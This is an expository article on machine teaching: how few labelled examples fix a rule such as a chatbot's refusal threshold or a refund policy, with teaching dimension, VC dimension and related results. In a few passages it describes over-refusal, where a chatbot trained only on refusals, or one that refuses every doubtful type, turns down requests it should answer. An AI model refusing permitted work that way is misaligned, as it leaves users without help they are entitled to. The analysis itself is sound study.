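# Choosing training examples that pin down intended behavior at the boundaries

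## When a set of examples fixes a rule

Machine teaching is the study of how to choose a good set of training examples, preferably a small one, when the person choosing them already knows what the learner should do. This reverses the usual problem in machine learning, which is to find a good rule from existing data. Computer scientists worked out the basic theory around 1990, for yes-or-no rules and idealised learners. The question now matters in practice to companies that train AI systems by example, because much of what such a system has to get right lies near a boundary, such as the one between the most alarming chemistry question it should still answer and the mildest one it should refuse.

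Suppose every request to a chatbot arrives with a risk score, a whole number from 1 to 100, and the chatbot should refuse requests that score 70 or more and answer the rest. The developer can't enter the number 70 directly and can only show the chatbot example requests, each labeled with the correct response, "answer" or "refuse". How many examples does she need, and which ones?

### The smallest set that works

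A *rule* here is a function that sorts every case into acceptable or unacceptable (learning theory calls it a concept). "Refuse from 70 upward" is a rule. The *rule class* is the set of rules the learner can consider. In this example, the learner assumes there is a cut-off but does not know where it is. The class therefore has 101 rules, one for each threshold from 1 (refuse everything) to 100, and one that refuses nothing, which can count as threshold 101. A rule is *consistent* with a set of labelled examples if it labels every one of them correctly.

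Say the developer shows a request with a score of 40, labelled "answer", and one with a score of 90, labelled "refuse". The request at 40 eliminates every threshold up to 40, and the request at 90 eliminates every threshold above 90. Fifty rules remain, with thresholds from 41 to 90, and they disagree about every score from 41 to 89. A learner could fit both examples and still refuse nearly half of the requests it should answer.

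Now suppose she shows 69, labelled "answer", and 70, labelled "refuse". Only one threshold fits both examples, so they form a *teaching set*, which Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026) define in *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* as a small set of labelled examples consistent only with the target rule.

Teaching the rule "refuse from 70" takes at least two examples, one at score 69 and one at 70. "Refuse from 69" and "refuse from 70" disagree only about 69, so only an example at that score can separate them. Likewise, only an example at 70 can separate "refuse from 70" from "refuse from 71". These two are *boundary examples*, close to the point where the correct answer changes, and this class of rules needs no others. At the two ends of the scale one example is enough. For instance, a refusal at score 1 implies that the chatbot should refuse everything. Liu and Zhu (2015),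 in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, work through the same case with the integers 1 to 10 and eleven thresholds, and also find that a threshold in the middle needs two examples and a threshold at either end needs one.

The *teaching dimension* of a rule class is the size of the smallest teaching set for its hardest rule. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, write it as

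$$\mathrm{TD}(C) = \max_{c \in C} \; \min_{\tau \in T(c)} |\tau|,$$

where $C$ is the rule class, $c$ is a rule in it, $T(c)$ collects all the teaching sets for $c$, and $|\tau|$ is the number of examples in one of them. The inner minimum finds the cheapest way to teach each rule, and the outer maximum picks the rule for which even the cheapest way costs most. For the thresholds the answer is 2. (Shinohara and Miyano arrived at much the same framework independently.)

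A teacher and learner could agree beforehand that a single example with score 70, whatever its label, means "the threshold is 70". One example would then be enough to teach any threshold on the scale, but it would serve as a code word rather than as evidence. Goldman and Kearns rule this out by requiring that the examples work for *any* consistent learner, including one that does not use the agreement.

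### Chosen, queried and random examples

To see the value of having the developer choose the examples, suppose the learner chooses them instead. The learner names a score, and the developer supplies the correct response. The efficient strategy is to roughly halve the set of possible thresholds with each question. The learner starts with a request near the middle, at 51. If the label is "refuse", the thresholds from 1 to 51 remain; if it is "answer", those from 52 to 101 remain. Continuing this way shrinks the 101 candidates to at most 51, then 26, 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1, which takes seven questions. Six are not always enough, because six yes-or-no answers distinguish at most $2^6 = 64$ possibilities.

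With the true threshold at 70, one such run identifies it in six questions, asking about 51, 76, 64, 70, 67 and 69. The questions have to include both neighbours, 69 and 70. The learner needs the other four to find these neighbours, while the developer knew them from the start. No learner can identify a rule with fewer questions than there are examples in its smallest teaching set, because any questions and answers that single out the rule are themselves a teaching set.

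Random examples are much slower. Suppose that each request has a score drawn uniformly from 1 to 100, with repeats possible. Two of the hundred scores are useful at first, so the wait for one of them averages $100/2 = 50$ draws. After that only one useful score is left, and the wait for it averages another 100. The total is 150. An average hides a good deal here: after 150 draws the chance that both neighbours have appeared is only about 61 percent, and it takes 366 draws to bring it to 95 percent. (If scores never repeat, the average falls to about 67.)

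*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) makes the same comparison on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, where the learner must locate the true threshold to within a small error. For an error of 0.001, random sampling needs on the order of 1,000 examples, a learner that asks its own questions needs around 10, and a teacher needs two. The teacher still needs only two for a smaller error, because she can move them closer together.

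Random sampling needs most of its examples to gain the last bit of precision. After 50 uniform draws, the nearest labelled scores usually lie within a few points of the threshold, which is close enough for many purposes. But real requests are not spread uniformly across scores. If one request in 10,000 has a score of 69 and another one in 10,000 has a score of 70, it takes an average of 15,000 requests to see both. A developer who trains on whatever her users send may have a lot of data but almost none from the region where the correct answer changes.

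Zhu and colleagues distinguish *constructive* teaching, where the teacher can make up any example she needs, from *pool-based* teaching, where she must choose from a finite pool of real items. If the pool has nothing between 68 and 72, the best available pair still leaves four possible thresholds, 69 to 72.

### Why a teacher who knows the rule still needs examples

In the toy case, a developer who knows the threshold doesn't need training examples, because one line of code could apply it.

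Real requests carry no risk score, though. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a geologist who can sort rocks into igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic, and who can't transfer that ability directly to a student but can choose informative rocks to tech with. They also describe a person who wants to automate the extraction of certain information from web pages. This person recognises the right information on sight and can give many examples of it, but may be unable to state the rule in terms a machine could apply. Similarly, a developer who can tell a good refusal from a bad one often can't write down the rule she is using.

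Even if a teacher can write down a rule, she may not be able to put it directly into a neural network. The network stores what it has learned in a very large number of numerical weights, none of which is identified as the rule's threshold. Zhu and colleagues compare teaching to sending a coded message. The target rule is the message, the training set is the coded text, and the learning algorithm is a fixed decoder that turns training sets into trained models. The teacher cannot bypass the decoder, so she has to look for a training set that produces the rule she intends.

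### Demonstrations and comparisons

Training sets for language models rarely consist of bare labels. They often include *demonstrations*, which are examples of the intended behaviour. A demonstration can be a good response written out in full or, for a system that acts in an environment, an expert's path. Another common type of example is the *comparison*, a judgement that one of two behaviours is better. For language models, this is a preference pair, two responses to the same request with the better one marked. Developers usually use both types in *fine-tuning*, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. The model already answers some requests and refuses others, so the new examples have to shift an existing boundary.

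Demonstrations can fail when they all come from one side of the boundary. Suppose the developer collects only requests that the chatbot should refuse, covering every score from 70 to 100, each with an exemplary refusal. The rule "refuse everything" fits that dataset without error, and so does every other threshold below 70. The likely result is *over-refusal*, where the chatbot refuses requests it should answer. More examples of correct refusals won't fix this, but in the toy class, one answered request at 69 would. Experiments on political requests put a real chatbot in roughly this situation.

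Comparisons need a little more machinery, because people who compare two responses do not always agree. The standard model comes from Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. It gives each response a score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on learning models of an environment from human preferences, applies the formula to pairs of recorded behaviours. For two responses $A$ and $B$ with scores $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, the probability that a judge prefers $A$ is

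$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

Training then adjusts the scores until the judgements in the dataset come out as probable as possible.

The *margin* is the difference in score between two compared responses, $r(A) - r(B)$. A margin of 0 gives $A$ a 50 percent chance of being preferred, a margin of 1 gives it 73 percent, and a margin of 3 gives it 95 percent. A margin means little without the name of the scorer, since a panel of human raters, a separate scoring model and the model in training can all give the same two responses different margins.

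Adding 10 to every score leaves the formula's probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. Comparisons can therefore show that one response is better than another, but not that either is acceptable. A valid preference pair can consist of a bad response and a worse one. To specify a boundary with comparisons, the developer has to build it into the options. For instance, the developer can pair an answer with a refusal at score 69, where the answer should win, and again at score 70, where the refusal should win.

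### What the two-example result assumes

Two examples fix the threshold only because the toy case assumes so much. Mansouri, Chen and colleagues (2020) state the usual assumptions in *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching*. The teacher and learner both know the rule class and how the learner ranks the rules that fit the examples, and every label comes from the target rule. A developer with a real system can't take any of these assumptions for granted.

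**The teacher knows the rule class.** If the learner also considers bands, such as "refuse from 70 to 85, answer above that", the examples at 69 and 70 no longer fix the rule, and the developer needs a third example, a refusal at 100. If the learner considers every possible way of sorting 100 scores, there are $2^{100}$ rules, and $2^{98}$ of them fit the first two examples. The developer would then have to label all 100 scores. A language model also receives text rather than scores, so it could learn a rule based on some other feature of the requests. If the request at 69 happens to be in English and the request at 70 in French, "refuse requests in French" fits both examples as well as the intended rule does.

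**The teacher knows how the learner chooses among rules that fit.** The teacher needs this knowledge only when the teaching set is incomplete, because a complete set leaves just one rule that fits. After "answer at 40" and "refuse at 90", a cautious learner that always takes the lowest possible threshold chooses 41, a permissive one chooses 90, and one that splits the difference chooses a threshold near 65. A developer who knows that the learner is cautious can teach it the threshold 70 exactly with the single example "answer at 69". Sometimes she has to rely on such knowledge. Liu and Zhu point out that if thresholds can be any real number, no finite set of examples eliminates all the wrong ones, but two examples are enough for a learner known to put its boundary halfway between them. The developer of a large neural network has the complete code of the learning algorithm but still cannot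 tell from it which of the many fitting rules the network will learn. The learner may not even settle on a rule that fits. Telle and colleagues note that people and language models both make mistakes, and not always the same ones, when they check a rule against an example.

**The teacher gives correct labels.** A minimal teaching set has no redundancy, so a single wrong label can exclude the intended rule. If 69 is mislabelled "refuse", thresholds 1 to 69 fit the data and the intended one does not. If both labels are swapped, no threshold fits. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on training language models from human feedback, human preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on context and framing. Labelling errors are most likely near the boundary, which is where the theory places its examples. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a pair with a margin of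 3 gets the "wrong" label about 5 times in 100, and a pair with a margin of 0.2 gets it about 45 times in 100.

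## How many examples it takes to teach a yes-or-no rule

Two examples are enough to teach any threshold, however long the scale. Other classes of rules that look just as simple need far more examples, and some that look complicated need very few.

### At most one forbidden type

Suppose a company sorts the requests to its chatbot into 50 types, and its policy forbids at most one of them. If the learner is given only this information, its rule class has 51 rules: 50 that each forbid one type, and one that forbids nothing.

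If the policy forbids type 7, the developer needs only one example, a type 7 request labelled "refuse", because every other rule in the class allows type 7. If the policy forbids nothing, she can only show allowed requests, and each one eliminates just one rule. Labelling a type 1 request "answer" shows that type 1 is allowed, but one of the other 49 types could still be forbidden. After examples of 49 types, two rules still fit, so she has to show all 50.

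The teaching dimension is the number of examples needed to teach the hardest rule in a class, which here is 50. Goldman and Kearns use a class of this form to illustrate the worst case. One example is always enough to rule out each wrong rule, so a class of 51 rules never needs more than 50 examples, and this one needs all 50. They also prove that any class this hard contains a rule whose removal lets each remaining rule be taught with one example. Here that rule is "nothing is forbidden".

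### Learners that expect a helpful teacher

Most people wouldn't need the 50 examples. If a new employee hears that there may be one forbidden type and the trainer then names none, the employee will conclude that there is none, because a competent trainer would have mentioned it.

*Recursive teaching* assumes a learner that makes this inference. Doliwa, Fan and colleagues (2014), in *Recursive Teaching Dimension, VC-Dimension and Sample Compression*, describe it in terms of nested layers. The outermost layer holds the rules that are easiest to teach, the next layer holds the easiest of those that remain, and so on. In the case above, the 50 rules with an exception form the outermost layer, and each takes one example to teach. Only "nothing is forbidden" is left, and it needs no examples because there is no other rule to distinguish it from.

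More exactly, a *teaching plan* puts all the rules in some order, $c_1, \dots, c_N$, and gives each rule $c_t$ a set of examples $S_t$ that fits $c_t$ and none of the rules after it. The *recursive teaching dimension* is the size of the largest set in the best plan:

$$\mathrm{RTD}(C) = \min_{\text{plans}} \; \max_{t} |S_t|.$$

For the 50 types it is 1, where the ordinary teaching dimension is 50.

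The saving depends on a learner that takes into account how the examples were chosen. Zhu and colleagues point out that most learners do not anticipate teaching. A standard algorithm treats its training data as a random draw, so it infers nothing from the absence of an example. A learner that does draw conclusions from missing examples carries a different risk, because if the developer forgets to show an exception, the learner treats it as allowed.

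When a teacher and learner can coordinate, a restriction is needed to stop them from simply agreeing on a code. The usual one goes back to Goldman and Mathias in the 1990s. As Mansouri and colleagues explain it, a learner that has settled on a rule must keep that rule when given more examples that agree with it.

Suppose a code for the 50 types uses "type 7 is allowed" to mean "type 8 is forbidden", "type 19 is allowed" to mean "type 20 is forbidden", and so on. A learner that sees type 7 allowed settles on "type 8 is forbidden". If it then sees type 19 allowed, the ban requires it to keep that rule, because the new example agrees with it. Likewise, a learner that starts with type 19 has to keep "type 20 is forbidden" after seeing type 7. The two learners would have to give different answers from the same two examples, so the ban excludes the code.

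The code fails because each of the two rules fits the other's example. *Non-clashing teaching* rules this out. It gives every rule a set of correctly labelled examples, and for any two different rules, at least one must fail to fit the other's set. The *non-clashing teaching dimension* is the smallest possible size of the largest set in such an assignment. According to *Non-Clashing Teaching in Graphs* (Bhore, Khazaliya and Mc Inerney, 2026), no other method that presents all its examples at once and obeys this restriction can achieve a smaller number.

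Every teaching plan is non-clashing, because each set in it excludes all the later rules. But a non-clashing assignment can be cheaper than any plan. Suppose there are only two request types, A and B, and the policy may forbid either, both or neither:

| Rule | Example shown | Rules that fit the example |
|---|---|---|
| Both allowed | A is allowed | Both allowed; only B forbidden |
| Only B forbidden | B is forbidden | Only B forbidden; both forbidden |
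| Both forbidden | A is forbidden | Both forbidden; only A forbidden |
| Only A forbidden | B is allowed | Only A forbidden; both allowed |

Any single example fits two of the four rules, so no rule can come first in a plan that uses one example per rule, and the recursive dimension is 2. The table still works with one example per rule. Each example also fits the rule in the next row (the last row leads back to the first), but the next row's example never fits the rule before it, so the non-clashing dimension is 1. The learner needs to have the table, and "A is allowed" is an odd way to say that B is allowed too. The ban on clashes removes codes that contradict themselves, but it still lets the teacher and learner rely a good deal on convention.

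### A policy with two conditions

Now suppose a customer-service agent may approve a refund on its own if the amount is between \$20 and \$200 and the purchase is between 3 and 30 days old. It has to refer everything else to a person. The learner knows that the policy sets a lower and an upper limit on each quantity, in whole dollars and whole days, but doesn't know the limits. If amounts run from \$1 to \$1,000 and ages from 0 to 364 days, about 33 billion policies have this form. Six examples pick out the right one:

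| Amount | Age | Label | Limit it fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$20 | 3 days | approve | |
| \$200 | 30 days | approve | |
| \$19 | 3 days | refer | lowest amount |
| \$20 | 2 days | refer | lowest age |
| \$201 | 30 days | refer | highest amount |
| \$200 | 31 days | refer | highest age |

The policy is a rectangle on a chart with amount on one axis and age on the other. The two approvals are opposite corners, and any rectangle that contains both also contains everything between them, which rules out every policy that is too strict. Each referral lies one step outside one side and rules out any rectangle that extends further in that direction.

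Goldman and Kearns prove the general result. A box in $d$ dimensions, meaning a policy with a lower and an upper limit on each of $d$ quantities, takes $2 + 2d$ examples: two opposite corners inside and one point just outside each of the $2d$ faces. Fewer won't do. With only one approval, the box that contains that single point would fit. And a single referral can't block two faces. It has to lie outside the box, and if two larger boxes each extend the original by one step at a different face, they share no point outside it. The cost rises slowly, so a policy with limits on 20 quantities takes 42 examples. (If a limit coincides with the end of the scale, its example drops out.)

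Each referral is useful because it breaks one condition and satisfies the other. A request for \$900 on a purchase 200 days old is also a correct referral, but it doesn't show whether the amount or the age was the problem. Comparing the approval at \$200 and 30 days with the referral at \$201 and 30 days shows that the amount was the problem. Two nearly identical examples with different correct answers form a *contrast pair*.

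Contrast pairs also teach policies made of yes-or-no conditions. Suppose an agent may release a record only if the user has logged in, owns the account and has given consent, and the learner must find these three requirements among 20 recorded facts. Goldman and Kearns show that a rule with $r$ requirements takes $r + 1$ examples (or one fewer if every recorded fact is a requirement), so the developer needs four here. In the first, only the three required facts hold and the agent releases the record, which shows that none of the other 17 is necessary. Each of the other three makes one required fact false, and the agent declines.

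A learner that assumes its examples were chosen to teach it can learn from fewer of them. Doliwa and colleagues give the recursive teaching dimension of boxes as 2, whatever the number of dimensions. The teaching plan covers larger boxes before the smaller ones inside them, so two opposite corners are enough for a learner that always picks the smallest box that fits. In the refund policy, two approvals at opposite corners are enough if the learner approves nothing beyond what its examples require. A less strict learner can't tell from the same two approvals where the limits are.

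### Teaching and learning from random examples

The *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the standard measure of how hard a class of rules is to learn from random examples. A class *shatters* a set of cases if its rules can produce every possible yes-or-no labelling of those cases. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters.

With 50 types and at most one forbidden, the class shatters any single type, because some rule allows it and another forbids it. It shatters no two types, because no rule forbids both, so the VC dimension is 1. For rectangles, the VC dimension is 4. If four points are placed like the tips of a plus sign, some rectangle can enclose any subset of them and leave out the rest. No five points can be shattered, because any rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest points also contains whatever is left. In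 $d$ dimensions, the VC dimension is $2d$.

According to *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a good learner needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ random examples, where $d$ is the VC dimension and $\varepsilon$ is the share of cases on which the learner may still be wrong. For the refund policy, an error of one in a thousand takes thousands of random examples, while six chosen ones leave no error.

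The VC dimension and the teaching dimension measure success differently, so the values of 1 and 50 for the 50 types don't show that random examples work better than chosen ones. If all the types are equally common, a learner that guesses "nothing is forbidden" without seeing any examples is wrong on at most 2 percent of requests, which is acceptable if the tolerance is 2 percent. To be certain that there is no exception, a learner with random examples has to see all 50 types, which takes about 225 draws on average. The difference between being nearly right and being certain matters if the forbidden type is rare and answering it would cause serious harm.

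The teaching dimension can also be smaller than the VC dimension. Goldman and Kearns build a class in which each rule has one case that it alone labels positive, plus a few shared cases on which the rules produce every combination of labels. With 1,024 rules and ten shared cases, the teaching dimension is 1 and the VC dimension is 10. In general, then, you can't infer much about one number from the other.

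### Can the VC dimension limit the cost of teaching?

The recursive dimension tracks the VC dimension, at least roughly. Doliwa and colleagues show that the recursive dimension is no larger than the VC dimension for several broad families, including all classes of VC dimension 1 and all classes in which the overlap of any two rules is also a rule in the class, such as boxes. They also give an exception that Manfred Warmuth sent them, a class of ten rules over five cases. No smaller class has a recursive dimension above its VC dimension.

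Warmuth's class can be described as a set of policies over five request types arranged in a ring. Each policy forbids two neighbouring types and either allows or forbids the type opposite them. There are five neighbouring pairs, so there are ten policies. The VC dimension is 2, but two examples are never enough to single out a policy. For any two types, two policies forbid both, two allow both, three forbid only the first, and three forbid only the second. The first policy in any teaching plan therefore needs three examples, so the recursive dimension is 3.

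Doliwa and colleagues combine $n$ copies of this class to get a VC dimension of $2n$ and a recursive dimension of $3n$, so the gap can grow without limit while the ratio stays at 1.5. No one knows whether the recursive dimension is always at most some constant multiple of the VC dimension. Hu, Wu, Li and Wang proved in 2017 that it is at most of the order of the VC dimension *squared*, and Simon and Telle (2026), in *Matching-based Parameters in Machine Teaching*, still describe this as the best known bound. *RTD-Conjecture and Concept Classes Induced by Graphs* (2025) studies the question for classes built from graphs. *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions* (2025) shows the limits of one proof method, building a teaching set greedily, by giving classes where it works badly even though one of the rules has a teaching set of two examples. Teaching is easier when the teacher can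 see the learner's current guess after every example, and Mansouri and colleagues found learners for this setting that need a number of examples only proportional to the VC dimension.

A related problem, *sample compression*, is whether a learner can throw away most of a labelled dataset and still recover every label from the few examples it kept. For a dataset labelled by a rectangle, it is enough to keep the outermost positive example on each side, four in total. In November 2026, Cai and colleagues proved that for any class of VC dimension $d$, on the order of $d^2 \log^2 d$ examples and a short note are enough. The earlier bound was exponential in $d$. An AI system found the proof on its own. The result does not settle the teaching question, because a compression scheme may use any private agreement about what the kept examples mean.

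The conjecture for non-clashing teaching is stronger. It says that the dimension never exceeds the VC dimension. Liu and Li (2026), in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, announce a proof for all finite classes. Their procedure looks for sets of $d$ examples that fit only one rule, where $d$ is the VC dimension. It assigns those sets to their rules, removes the rules and repeats. In Lemma 2, they assert that every round finds at least one such set.

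Warmuth's class contradicts the lemma in the first round. There $d$ is 2, and every pair of examples fits two or three policies, so the procedure has nothing to assign. The lemma would in fact prove too much. Removing rules one after another in this way produces a teaching plan, so the recursive dimension would never exceed the VC dimension either, and Doliwa and colleagues had already shown that it can. (Liu and Li illustrate the procedure on a different class of ten rules, where three pairs of examples do single out a rule at the start.)

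The proof fails, but the conjecture may still be true, and it holds for Warmuth's class itself. For a policy that forbids only two neighbouring types, the examples are those two types, both labelled forbidden. For the policy that forbids types 1, 2 and 4, they are types 1 and 4, also labelled forbidden. Each remaining three-type policy uses the same pattern, moved one step further round the ring each time. Some of these pairs fit a second policy, but no two policies fit each other's examples, so two examples per policy are enough.

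In October, Khazaliya and Kuske (2026) still called the general question open in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*. They confirm the conjecture for one family, in which each rule picks out a point of a network and its direct neighbours, and the network can be drawn on paper without crossing lines. Two examples per rule are always enough for this family, whereas Bhore and colleagues had needed up to five.

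### Finding the smallest teaching set

Even when a small teaching set exists, the developer has to find it. Goldman and Kearns show that finding the smallest one is equivalent to the *set-cover problem*, where the task is to cover every object in a list with as few sets as possible from a given collection. In teaching, the objects are the wrong rules, and each possible example stands for the set of wrong rules it eliminates. A teaching set is a choice of examples that together eliminate all the wrong rules.

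When the 50-type policy has no exception, each example rules out only one of the 50 wrong rules, so teaching the policy takes all 50 examples. If type 7 is forbidden, the single example "refuse type 7" rules out every wrong rule.

Set cover is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm always finds the smallest cover in a reasonable time, and one exists only if P equals NP. Finding a smallest teaching set is therefore also NP-hard, and Goldman and Kearns note that this holds even if each case is a positive example for at most three rules. Having the teacher and learner agree on a convention does not make the search easy either. For the flat networks that Khazaliya and Kuske study, it is NP-hard to decide whether one example per rule would be enough instead of two.

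A simple approximation, the greedy method, is to keep choosing the example that eliminates the most remaining wrong rules. This can choose more examples than necessary. Suppose example X eliminates wrong rules 1, 2 and 3, Y eliminates 4, 5 and 6, and Z eliminates 1, 2, 4 and 5. X and Y are enough together, but the greedy method starts with Z and then needs both of the others. Still, the set it finds is larger than the smallest one by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of wrong rules. For a million wrong rules, that factor is about 14.

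The hardness result applies to arbitrary lists of rules. For boxes, the developer can write down the best six or 42 examples directly, because she knows what every competing rule looks like. With a language model, she doesn't have that structure or a list of the rules the model might learn, so she can't even set up the covering problem exactly.

### When the learner only has to produce valid outputs

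So far the learner has had to recover the whole rule. A system that writes text might need less, since it could produce only acceptable outputs without working out all the others that would be acceptable. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (Mansouri, Pour and colleagues, 2026) studies teaching sets for this goal. The learner knows a collection of candidate *languages*, each an infinite set of valid outputs. It sees valid examples from one of them and has to name an infinite set of outputs that are all valid in that language. To rule out secret codes, the learner must succeed on every series of valid examples that contains the teaching set.

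One of their constructions closely resembles the 50-type policy. The outputs are strings of 0s and 1s. Either every string is valid, or every string is valid except one with fewer than six digits. There are 63 strings that short, counting the empty one, so there are 64 candidate languages. Identifying the language in which every string is valid takes at least 63 examples, one for each possible exception. But the learner can produce valid strings without any examples by sticking to strings of six digits or more.

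A chatbot can do the same by refusing all 50 doubtful types of request. It will never answer a forbidden request, but it will refuse at least 49 types that it should answer. Guaranteeing valid output therefore does not prevent over-refusal.

If the collection of candidate languages is finite, one example is always enough, even for a learner that must be certain its outputs are valid. We can group the outputs of the true language by which other candidates also contain them. There are finitely many groups, so at least one is infinite. If the example comes from an infinite group, every candidate that contains the example contains the whole group, so the learner can safely produce every output in the group.

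Infinite collections are harder. Suppose the outputs are the whole numbers from 1 upward, and exactly one is forbidden. A learner can always guess that the forbidden number is the smallest one it hasn't seen. Once every number below the forbidden one has appeared, the guess is right and stays right, but the learner can never be certain, because after any finite set of examples, any unseen number might still be the forbidden one. If it's also possible that nothing is forbidden, a suitable learner still needs only one example to guarantee that its outputs are valid from then on. But Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas had already proved that no learner can always settle on a fixed set of valid outputs, however many examples it sees.

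## Teaching learners that have habits or make mistakes

The counts so far assume a learner that keeps every rule consistent with its examples and never misjudges whether a rule fits. Most machine-learning programs keep only one rule, and language models sometimes misread an example. Either difference can change which examples teach a rule.

### Learners that settle on one rule

Suppose a rule accepts a request if $3x + 4y$ is at least 10, where $x$ and $y$ are two measured features of the request. The boundary is the line $3x + 4y = 10$. The developer shows the learner the point (2.6, 1.8), labelled "accept", and the point (1.4, 0.2), labelled "reject". Infinitely many lines separate these points, so a learner that keeps every rule that fits the examples is still far from identifying the right one.

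A *support vector machine*, a standard learning algorithm, chooses whichever of these lines runs down the middle of the widest empty strip between the accepted and rejected points. With one point on each side, that line cuts the segment between them in half at a right angle. Here the midpoint is (2, 1), and the segment runs 1.2 across and 1.6 up, which is the direction (3, 4). The perpendicular line through the midpoint is $3x + 4y = 10$, so the two examples teach the boundary exactly.

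Liu and Zhu prove that two examples are enough to teach this learner in any number of dimensions. Two are enough even with 1,000 features, where the VC dimension of such boundaries is 1,001. The same holds for logistic regression. Either learner needs only one example if its boundary must pass through the origin.

There is a limit to how close together the two examples can be. The learner gives each case $z$ a score $w \cdot z + b$, where $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ is an offset, and accepts cases that score above zero. It chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

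$$\sum_i \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - \ell_i (w \cdot z_i + b)\bigr) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2,$$

where the label $\ell_i$ is $+1$ for "accept" and $-1$ for "reject". The first part penalises any example that does not score at least 1 on the correct side of zero. The second part penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly.

A learner needs large weights to give two nearby points clearly different scores. In Liu and Zhu's construction, a pair at distance $D$ takes about $4\lambda/D^2$ examples in total, with a minimum of two. If $\lambda$ is 1, the pair above, at distance 2, needs only one copy of each point. If the developer moves the points to 0.2 apart, she needs 50 copies of each. With only one copy of each, the learner's weights stay small and some error remains. The boundary then has the right direction, but it could lie anywhere in a band nearly 10 units wide.

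The developer also has to know how the learner measures each feature. Suppose it stretches the $y$-axis tenfold, as if it had switched from centimetres to millimetres. The two points become (2.6, 18) and (1.4, 2), and the segment between them is now almost vertical. The line that cuts it in half at a right angle is almost flat. In the original units it is

$$3x + 400y = 406.$$

Both boundaries pass through (2, 1) and fit the examples, but they classify many other requests differently. The intended rule accepts a request at (6, 0) and rejects one at (0, 2), while the stretched learner does the opposite.

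A developer who knows about the stretch can choose points that correct for it. Labelling (3.5, 1.02) "accept" and (0.5, 0.98) "reject" teaches the stretched learner the intended line. Liu and Zhu's theory covers such cases with a matrix that sets how heavily the learner penalises the weight on each feature. Nobody can write this matrix for a language model, because nobody has a full list of the features the model uses.

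### Learners that misread examples

Suppose the intended rule is "numbers that end in 7", and the learner is also considering "prime numbers". Labelling 27 "yes" should eliminate the primes, since 27 is 3 times 9, but a learner that mistakes 27 for a prime will keep the wrong rule. Labelling 13 "no" eliminates the primes just as well, and few learners would misread it. Telle and colleagues use this case to show why a teacher should consider both how many wrong rules an example eliminates and how easily the learner can check it.

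A misreading can also eliminate the correct rule. In another of their cases, the learner has to choose between two rules that give different answers on two examples. When it checks whether a rule fits an example, it errs 10 percent of the time on the first example and 20 percent on the second. With the first example alone, it has to judge both rules correctly, which happens with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$.

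Whether a second example helps depends on how the learner handles apparent mismatches. A "naive" learner discards a rule the first time it seems not to fit. To succeed with both examples, it has to judge that the correct rule fits twice (72 percent) and catch the wrong rule at least once (98 percent), so its chance of success falls to about 71 percent. A "prudent" learner picks the rule that seems to fit the most examples, and its chance of success rises to 89 percent. Telle and colleagues prove that extra examples never hurt the prudent learner, as long as its error rate on each example is below one half and the same for every rule.

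No set of examples can guarantee success with learners like these, so Telle and colleagues ask for a set that probably teaches roughly the right rule. If $S$ is the set of examples, $L(S)$ the rule the learner picks and $c^*$ the intended rule, the requirement is

$$P\bigl[\mathrm{sim}(L(S), c^*) \ge q\bigr] \ge p.$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is the share of cases on which the two rules agree. With $q = 0.95$ and $p = 0.9$, the learner must have at least a 90 percent chance of picking a rule that is right on at least 95 percent of cases.

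The choice of $q$ matters a lot when the rule is about rare cases. "Multiples of 13" and "multiples of 17" agree on 87.4 percent of the numbers from 1 to 1,000, mostly because both exclude nearly all the numbers. If $q$ is 0.85, a learner that picks "multiples of 17" when the intended rule is "multiples of 13" counts as a success.

Telle and colleagues tested five rules of this type, the multiples of 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 among the numbers from 1 to 1,000. The learner was GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, set to reason as little as possible. They first measured how reliably the model could check each number against each rule, by asking it 20 times per pair whether the number was divisible by the rule's divisor. Then they took the numbers with exactly one of the five divisors and asked the model 100 times per number which divisor it was.

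If the model had checked a number reliably, it usually named the right rule. Its error rate for these numbers was often zero and always below 10 percent. For numbers that it checked unreliably, the error rate was often above 50 percent and sometimes 100. A simple selection method, which avoids numbers that other rules might also seem to fit, chose 10, 14, 11, 13 and 34 for the five rules, and the model was wrong at most 2 percent of the time. (A second method chose 305 for multiples of 11 and 132 for multiples of 13. Neither number is a multiple of its target, so the low error rates reported for them don't show that the method works.)

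Some numbers worked well as teaching examples even though the model often answered questions about them incorrectly. It got 79 percent of the separate yes-or-no questions about 305 wrong, but it always picked 5 from the list, perhaps because the last digit reveals the answer. An error rate that high also violates the condition under which extra examples are safe.

The single-number task is close to a repeat of the checking task, so we would expect some link between the two error rates. In a harder version, the model received two numbers and had to identify which of the five divides one but not the other. The link was weaker there, and the selection methods did badly, with error rates from 39 to 100 percent, compared with 80 percent for random guessing. Telle and colleagues report that stronger models make almost no mistakes with these rules, but we can't infer much from that about rules that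 are harder to check than divisibility.

Finding the smallest set of examples that meets the requirement is also slow. Telle and colleagues try every subset of the $m$ available examples, which takes time on the order of $2^m$. They argue that no method could do much better, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis and a stronger version of it. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve.

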